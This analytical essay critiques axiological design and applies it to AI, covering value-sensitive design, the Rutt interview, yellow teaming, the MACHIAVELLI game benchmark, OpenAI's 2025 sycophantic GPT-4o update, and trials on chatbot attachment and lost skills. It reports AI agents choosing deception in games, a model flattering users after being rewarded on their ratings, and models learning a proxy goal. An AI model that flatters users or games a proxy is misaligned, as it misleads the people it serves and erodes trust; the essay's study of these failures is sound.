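Value-sensitive design relies heavily on asking stakeholders what they value. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (2020) criticizes this approach because people may value things they ought not to, and because the method gives no moral justification for trading one value against another. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* (2026) similarly finds the method poorly equipped to tell defensible values from mere preferences. Some lists of values even include morning tea and a walk in the woods, according to *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* (2020).

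Axiological design could in principle do better, because it calls for "principled judgment about value". A designer could conclude that users want an addictive feed and that the company should not give them one. But somebody has to make that judgment, and Stein suggests a conversation between product staff, engineers, founders and social philosophers. This could leave a small group, many of them paid by the company, deciding what is good for billions of people. *Capability Sensitive Design* reports the criticism that value-sensitive design hides its practitioners' own opinions and so claims unearned moral authority. That criticism is stronger when designers overrule their users.

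A defender of axiological design can answer that designers already make such decisions. An engineer who ranks posts by engagement influences what billions of people read, and nobody elected the engineer either. This is a good reason to make the decisions openly, but it doesn't show who should make them.

The Consilience Project says that axiological design must find constructive ways to handle ethical disagreement, but it doesn't propose any. For example, the essay gives no procedure for deciding whether a phone should block revealing photographs when doing so might protect dignity in one community and insult it in another. Value-sensitive design gives more practical guidance on disagreement by asking designers to be open about their own values and to explain why they consulted some groups and left out others.

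### Rutt's objections

The most detailed public response to the essay is Stein's interview on The Jim Rutt Show. As an adviser to the project, Rutt is a sympathetic critic. He has also designed technology products for more than 40 years, and his objections are mostly practical.

#### Predicting distant effects

Rutt argued that prediction gets harder with every step from cause to effect. He doubted that a Harvard student could have foreseen that measuring a website's success by engagement would help spread QAnon, an American conspiracy theory. Stein agreed that nobody can reliably predict such distant effects, and that the inventors of the car could not have predicted interstate highways. But he said designers can predict some effects easily, and those who set out to make a product addictive should expect addicted users. For other effects, he proposed that designers think through several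 possible futures and that someone monitor the product after its release, as agencies monitor pollution from factories.

Monitoring social effects is harder than monitoring pollution. Inspectors can measure a chemical in a river and often trace it to a pipe, but researchers who study GPS still can't separate cause from effect.

Monitoring may also come too late. In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. Stein's monitoring would reveal the harm but would not make late changes easier, especially to something as hard to give up as the smartphone.

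The Consilience Project discusses an extreme case, leaded gasoline, in *Development in Progress*, its 2024 follow-up to the essay. In 1921 Thomas Midgley Jr., a chemist at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. The last country to ban leaded gasoline for cars did so in 2021. People had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, so ignorance explains only part of the delay.

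Another difficulty is that a technology may change the values people use to judge it. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) examined how people gave new meanings to privacy in online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small display. They think such early discussions allow modest forecasts based on evidence of how values are already changing.

If the essay is right that technologies change people's values, axiological design has a serious problem, because designers must decide whether to judge a product by the values people hold now or by those they will hold after using it. For example, people who grow up with GPS may never miss having a sense of direction. The Consilience Project would presumably appeal to universal values, so its failure to say what these are, beyond a few examples, matters a great deal.

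#### Paying for the work

Rutt also doubted that new companies could afford all this. In 1980 he worked at The Source, an early consumer online service that offered chat, email, bulletin boards and shopping. It had about $2 million in funding and kept losing money. Its staff were sure they were doing good and had no resources to study distant consequences, even though their decisions might shape an industry.

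Stein accepted that the present system of investment makes axiological design very difficult. He suggested that companies pool some of their money and staff, but admitted he didn't know how to bring this about. He also hoped that products that are good for people would win out, just as people who start eating healthy food may lose their taste for processed food. The comparison is not very encouraging, because processed food still sells extremely well.

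One of Rutt's stories offers some support for both sides. When he was about 26, he redesigned an email system that told senders when someone had opened their message. He decided, after perhaps 20 minutes' thought, that this was none of the sender's business and removed the feature. So some ethical design decisions take little time. But other people later found ways to track when recipients open their email, so one designer's good decision may not last if others have reason to reverse it.

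#### Licensing and advertising

Rutt worried that the proposal would lead to a government office that licensed every new product. He thought such an office would have stopped progress long ago. Stein said he was not recommending this. He thinks technology is too complicated for officials to control from above and that they can't regulate what nobody has yet invented. He would prefer that companies share responsibility, with some regulation.

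This reply fits poorly with his comparison to pollution. Factories cut their emissions partly because regulators can fine them or shut them down, and Stein asked why nobody shuts down TikTok in the same way. Companies that merely share responsibility cannot fine or shut down a rival that ignores it.

Rutt suggested that a ban on online advertising might do more good than anything else. A site that sells advertising earns more the longer people stay, while one that charges a flat monthly fee does not. Heavy users cost the subscription site more, so it has a reason to give people what they want quickly. Stein replied that a subscription service would still want customers to feel that they needed it, so that it could raise its price, and could still use software to choose posts that hold their attention. In his view, QAnon spread through personalized recommendations of posts and groups, and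 the advertisements beside them played no part.

Both could be right, since a ban would remove one reason to maximize people's time online but leave companies with the tools to do it. Neither offered evidence from services that already charge a subscription. Rutt's proposal would be easier to enforce, because a court could tell fairly easily whether a company was obeying it, but would find it much harder to tell whether a company was respecting its users' sanity.

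### Other responses and "Development in Progress"

The essay has otherwise attracted little visible response. It appears to have no published critical reviews, and there is no sign that academic researchers on values in design have engaged with it. There is also little evidence of interest among working designers. The link-sharing site upcarta lists one recommendation, from a Twitter user who named the essay in answer to a question about the most "mind-bending" thing people had read recently.

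The project's wider work has received some attention in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence to find the best ways to do good. One member asked why the movement so rarely discusses the project, since both worry about threats to civilization. Some who replied were suspicious of the "metacrisis", the idea that many global crises share underlying causes, or complained that they could find little clear writing about it. Another wanted specific problems paired with solutions, good evidence, and a way to check whether the solutions work. These comments were not about the 2022 essay, but the last request is a fair one to make of axiological design.

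*Development in Progress* partly meets it. In this follow-up, The Consilience Project argues that people should count a change as progress only if they have looked for its side effects and dealt with them as far as they reasonably can. Before inventing anything, they should ask whether the problem needs solving, whether they can remove its cause, and whether an existing technology would do.

If designers still need something new, the essay recommends "yellow teaming". The name comes from red teaming, in which people attack a plan or product to find out how it could fail. A yellow team asks what harm a product could do elsewhere if it succeeds. It considers what materials the product requires, which groups it would make more powerful, what users would do more or less of, and how competitors would respond. It also considers every use the design makes possible, including those its makers didn't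 intend. Twitter's designers built a service for short posts, for example, but propagandists could also use it to spread their messages with bots and anonymous accounts.

These questions are more useful to a designer than a general instruction to respect dignity. But they have no obvious stopping point, which makes Rutt's worry about small companies more pressing. The writers also claim that yellow teaming could have produced "a totally different kind of social media", but they don't describe a company that has used the method on a real product. They are more favorable to regulation in the follow-up than Stein was in the interview. They propose that developers of technologies that could cause a catastrophe should have to show that their products are safe before release.

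The follow-up's most concrete proposal is for social media platforms to promote posts that people on opposing sides both like, instead of whatever holds people's attention. Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter), already does something similar. It publishes a correction only when users who usually disagree both rate it as helpful. A platform could test the proposal by giving the new feed to a random group of users and measuring whether they became less hostile to their political opponents.

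## What the argument implies for AI

The Consilience Project published its essay in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and only one sentence in it concerns generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound). The Project writes that these systems could spread deepfakes everywhere and destroy shared knowledge, or could give each person summaries of the world's information "unique to our context and needs". It says law and culture will affect which future people get, but the design of the technology will matter most.

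The two outcomes are more similar than they look. If everybody reads a different summary, people may lose shared knowledge even if every summary is accurate. The essay's reasoning about second- and third-order effects implies that its hopeful example needs as much scrutiny as its alarming one.

Applying the essay to AI is easier if we separate the values a system acts on from its effects on users. AI researchers call the effort to give a system the right goals and values "alignment". Effects on users include changes in what people care about and in what they can do without help.

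A well-aligned system can still have bad effects. A homework assistant might be honest, patient and always correct, while the students who rely on it never learn to write an essay. A system that acts on bad values may also leave people's own values and skills unchanged, as when a program unfairly rejects loan applications from people who never deal with it directly. The essay's five propositions are mostly about effects on users, so progress on alignment would not address them.

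### Whether an AI system can embody values

Gabriel and Ghazavi argue in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) that no technology of scale is neutral, because each one makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely. A defender of neutrality can accept that technologies have this effect and still call them neutral, since a drought also changes which outcomes are likely without embodying any values.

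The argument in "Technology is Not Values Neutral" is stronger for AI than for simpler tools. Unlike a hammer, an AI system can respond differently to different situations, so designers can give it a richer set of values. It makes sense to ask whether an AI system is compassionate, because the question is about what it would do in a wide range of circumstances, whereas with a car people can at most ask whether compassion influenced the design.

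In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Torben Swoboda and Lode Lauwaert use this difference to argue against Joseph Pitt, who ties values to decisions. Pitt can say that a bridge makes no decisions, but an AI agent ranks its options and picks one.

Swoboda and Lauwaert also add a condition to their test of whether a design gives good reason to expect effects in line with a value: something inside the technology must represent that value. Their example, from the philosopher James Moor, is a cash machine that reliably shows customers their true balance. They deny that it embodies honesty, because nothing inside it represents honesty. This condition fits badly with their test, since the machine's design gives excellent reason to expect honest results. It would also exclude the sea dike, one of the best examples against neutrality. An AI system that meets this condition would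 show that some technology embodies values, but would not support the essay's claim that all technologies do.

The evidence comes from MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text adventure games in which researchers labeled players' actions for deception, killing, stealing and other wrongs. One agent learned to play purely for achievements. A second also had an "artificial conscience", a language model that scored each possible action for immorality and made the agent less likely to choose the worst ones. The second agent behaved better than the first in ten categories but worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. In a separate comparison, researchers told an agent built on the language model GPT-4 to be altruistic and not to lie, steal or harm anyone. It improved in every category except deception, where it did slightly worse.

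These results show that designers can make an agent's choices more moral overall, but they are less convincing for honesty, the value Swoboda and Lauwaert use to explain their idea. The GPT-4 result is also weaker evidence against neutrality than the artificial conscience result. GPT-4's improvement came from a paragraph of instructions, which anyone running the agent could delete or reverse, so a defender of neutrality could attribute the improvement to how the agent was used. That is harder to argue about a conscience that engineers have trained and built into the agent.

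### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. A model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated one of these models, GPT-4o. According to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model praised users too much, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

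Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. The company trusted the users' ratings over the testers' doubts and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, a process that took about a day.

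OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behavior even when users' ratings looked good.

OpenAI did not publish any measurement of how the update affected people. The closest evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a conflict. In every case, the forum had voted that the writer was wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

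Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model, randomly assigning each person to a sycophantic or non-sycophantic version. After eight rounds of conversation, people who used the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated their model's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

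The experiment measured intentions straight after one conversation, so it can't show how many people would have gone on to apologize. But the people who received worse advice liked it better, which explains why thumbs-up ratings are risky to train on.

"Nihilistic design" only partly describes this case, because OpenAI had written down its values in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The term better describes the decision to release the update, because OpenAI relied on users' approval to decide whether the model was good for them.

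In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2024) defines manipulation more precisely, as influence that is meant to be effective but is not chosen in order to show people good reasons. Manipulation in this sense does not require anyone to intend harm. In one of Klenk's examples, a website automatically tests several designs and keeps whichever sells most, even if that design works by tricking customers.

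Training on thumbs-up ratings is similar, since it favors whatever people approve of, whether or not it gives them a good reason to change their minds. The comparison isn't exact, because people also give a thumbs-down to wrong answers, and OpenAI used other signals that reward accuracy. Still, we can use Klenk's definition to identify what went wrong without supposing that anyone at OpenAI doubted that values exist.

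The case is also fairly encouraging about monitoring, which Stein recommended for effects that designers can't predict. OpenAI could withdraw the update in days because it runs the model on its own computers, whereas nobody could recall leaded gasoline so quickly. But flattery is easy to notice, and an effect that took weeks to develop and drew no complaints from users would be much harder to catch.

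### Loneliness and attachment

Two large trials have looked for slower effects. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

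People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This result has attracted concern, but participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned a time, so a difficult month might have caused both the loneliness and the longer conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists pre-registered questions for the trial about voice and conversation topics, but none about time spent.

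The randomized comparisons are more reassuring. For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though these advantages shrank with heavier use. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they can't tell whether four weeks of ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been. The average participant also used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day.

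*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that is a better test of the essay's argument because the researchers varied the design of the AI itself. They adjusted the internal activity of one open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

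At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was only four points. The gap in attachment widened. People who used the warm versions were about six points sadder when conversations ended than people who used the cold versions, and their sadness grew faster. Their sense that the AI understood them declined. Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

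Much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so the study's ending may partly explain it. The trial is still good evidence that a design choice can make people want something more while they enjoy it less. It also suggests that the brief ratings companies use in training overestimate how much people will like a warm model after a month.

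Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the most extreme version was less appealing. Ordinary chatbots are already somewhat warm. On a scale from −1 (coldest) to 1 (warmest), Kirk and colleagues place the median model released in 2025 at 0.28. People who used the warm versions were also more inclined to see the AI as a friend than as a tool, which is close to the essay's claim that technologies change how people think about relationships. But four weeks is too short to show whether people start to value their human friends less.

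### Lost skills

Some of the best evidence about skills comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. These systems raise few questions about alignment, because they do what doctors want. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomized trial of 685 patients in which doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of examinations with AI and 40.4% without it.

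A study in Poland examined how doctors who had become used to AI performed without it. It covered 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterward. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this drop.

The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed to the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advises caution about concluding that AI alone caused it. Sánchez also treats the finding as a signal that needs further testing.

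A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
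|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before. The less experienced doctors improved while they had it, but the improvement did not last.

The Norwegian result makes a large, general loss of skill less likely, though it doesn't refute the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues did not count polyps under 5 mm. Very small adenomas account for much of what AI helps doctors find, so doctors could have become worse at spotting them without any change in the Norwegian figures. The evidence that AI weakens this skill is mixed, as is the evidence that GPS weakens the sense of direction.

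Even if doctors really did lose skill, their values would not have changed, since they would care about finding cancer as much as before. How much the loss mattered would depend on how often they had to work without AI.

### Written values and their limits

AI companies now publish long statements of the values they want their models to act on. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution, which sets out how its model Claude should act and why. It is hard to accuse a company of ignoring values when it trains its model on such a document. In this respect, AI developers have gone further than the essay, which gives only a few examples of the values it recommends.

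But the GPT-4o case shows that a model can depart from its developer's written values. Developers try to prevent this through training. In one method, called Constitutional AI, a model compares its own answers with a list of principles and revises them. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that such methods can teach virtues as well as prohibitions.

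They also warn that even if developers specify the right goal, a model may learn a different one that was only correlated with it during training. For example, a model meant to give good advice might learn to give advice that people like, because people often like good advice. Its developers might notice the difference only when the advice people liked was not good.

Better training on written values would mainly improve the values a model acts on. A developer can write a rule against flattery and check single conversations for it. But the developer has to study users to learn whether they become more attached to the model, or worse at their jobs, over a month. The essay's criticism therefore still applies to companies that write down their values but don't measure how their products affect users over time.

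### Flourishing and changing preferences

Two proposals from 2026 would make an AI system's effects on its users part of alignment. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen and colleagues compare current alignment research to a psychology that studies only mental illness. They want AI systems that stay safe and also help people flourish, which can include health, meaning, good character and close relationships. They argue that training on people's preferences can work against flourishing, because people may prefer flattery to honest criticism.

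The proposal resembles axiological design and is open to the same objection, that a few companies would be choosing other people's values. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that their proposal could become paternalistic in this way. To avoid this, they would let users ask for a system that simply follows instructions or one that supports a long-term goal, and many communities and institutions would share oversight.

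This is a better answer than the essay gives, but it assumes that users' choices are independent of the technology. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reject that assumption. They argue that people partly form their preferences through the systems they use, so a developer cannot treat those preferences as a fixed target. They write the process as:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ∼ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

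Here x is the state of the world, θ the user's preferences, b the user's beliefs, a what the AI does and m how the product presents it. Together, these five determine how likely each possible next state of the world, preferences and beliefs is. The system's own actions can therefore change the goal, which stays fixed in ordinary reinforcement learning.

As with axiological design, it is unclear which preferences should count. One of Kanwal and Tran's rules is that users should still endorse what happened, judging by the preferences they have at the end. Used alone, this rule would reward a system for changing people until they approved of it. For example, someone who had listened to a flattering chatbot for a year might be happy with the result.

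Kanwal and Tran therefore add other limits, including one on how much conflict a system may create between a person's immediate wants and their deeper values. But somebody must still decide how much conflict or change to allow, and the system can only estimate preferences from what people say and do. They also discuss a stricter rule, which permits a system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the user might come to have. They reject it because the system would often have to do nothing.

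Letting users choose doesn't free developers from making value judgments. A user might ask a chatbot for blunt criticism and, after two months of using it, ask for praise instead. The developers would have to decide in advance whether the chatbot should follow the new request or remind the user of the old one.
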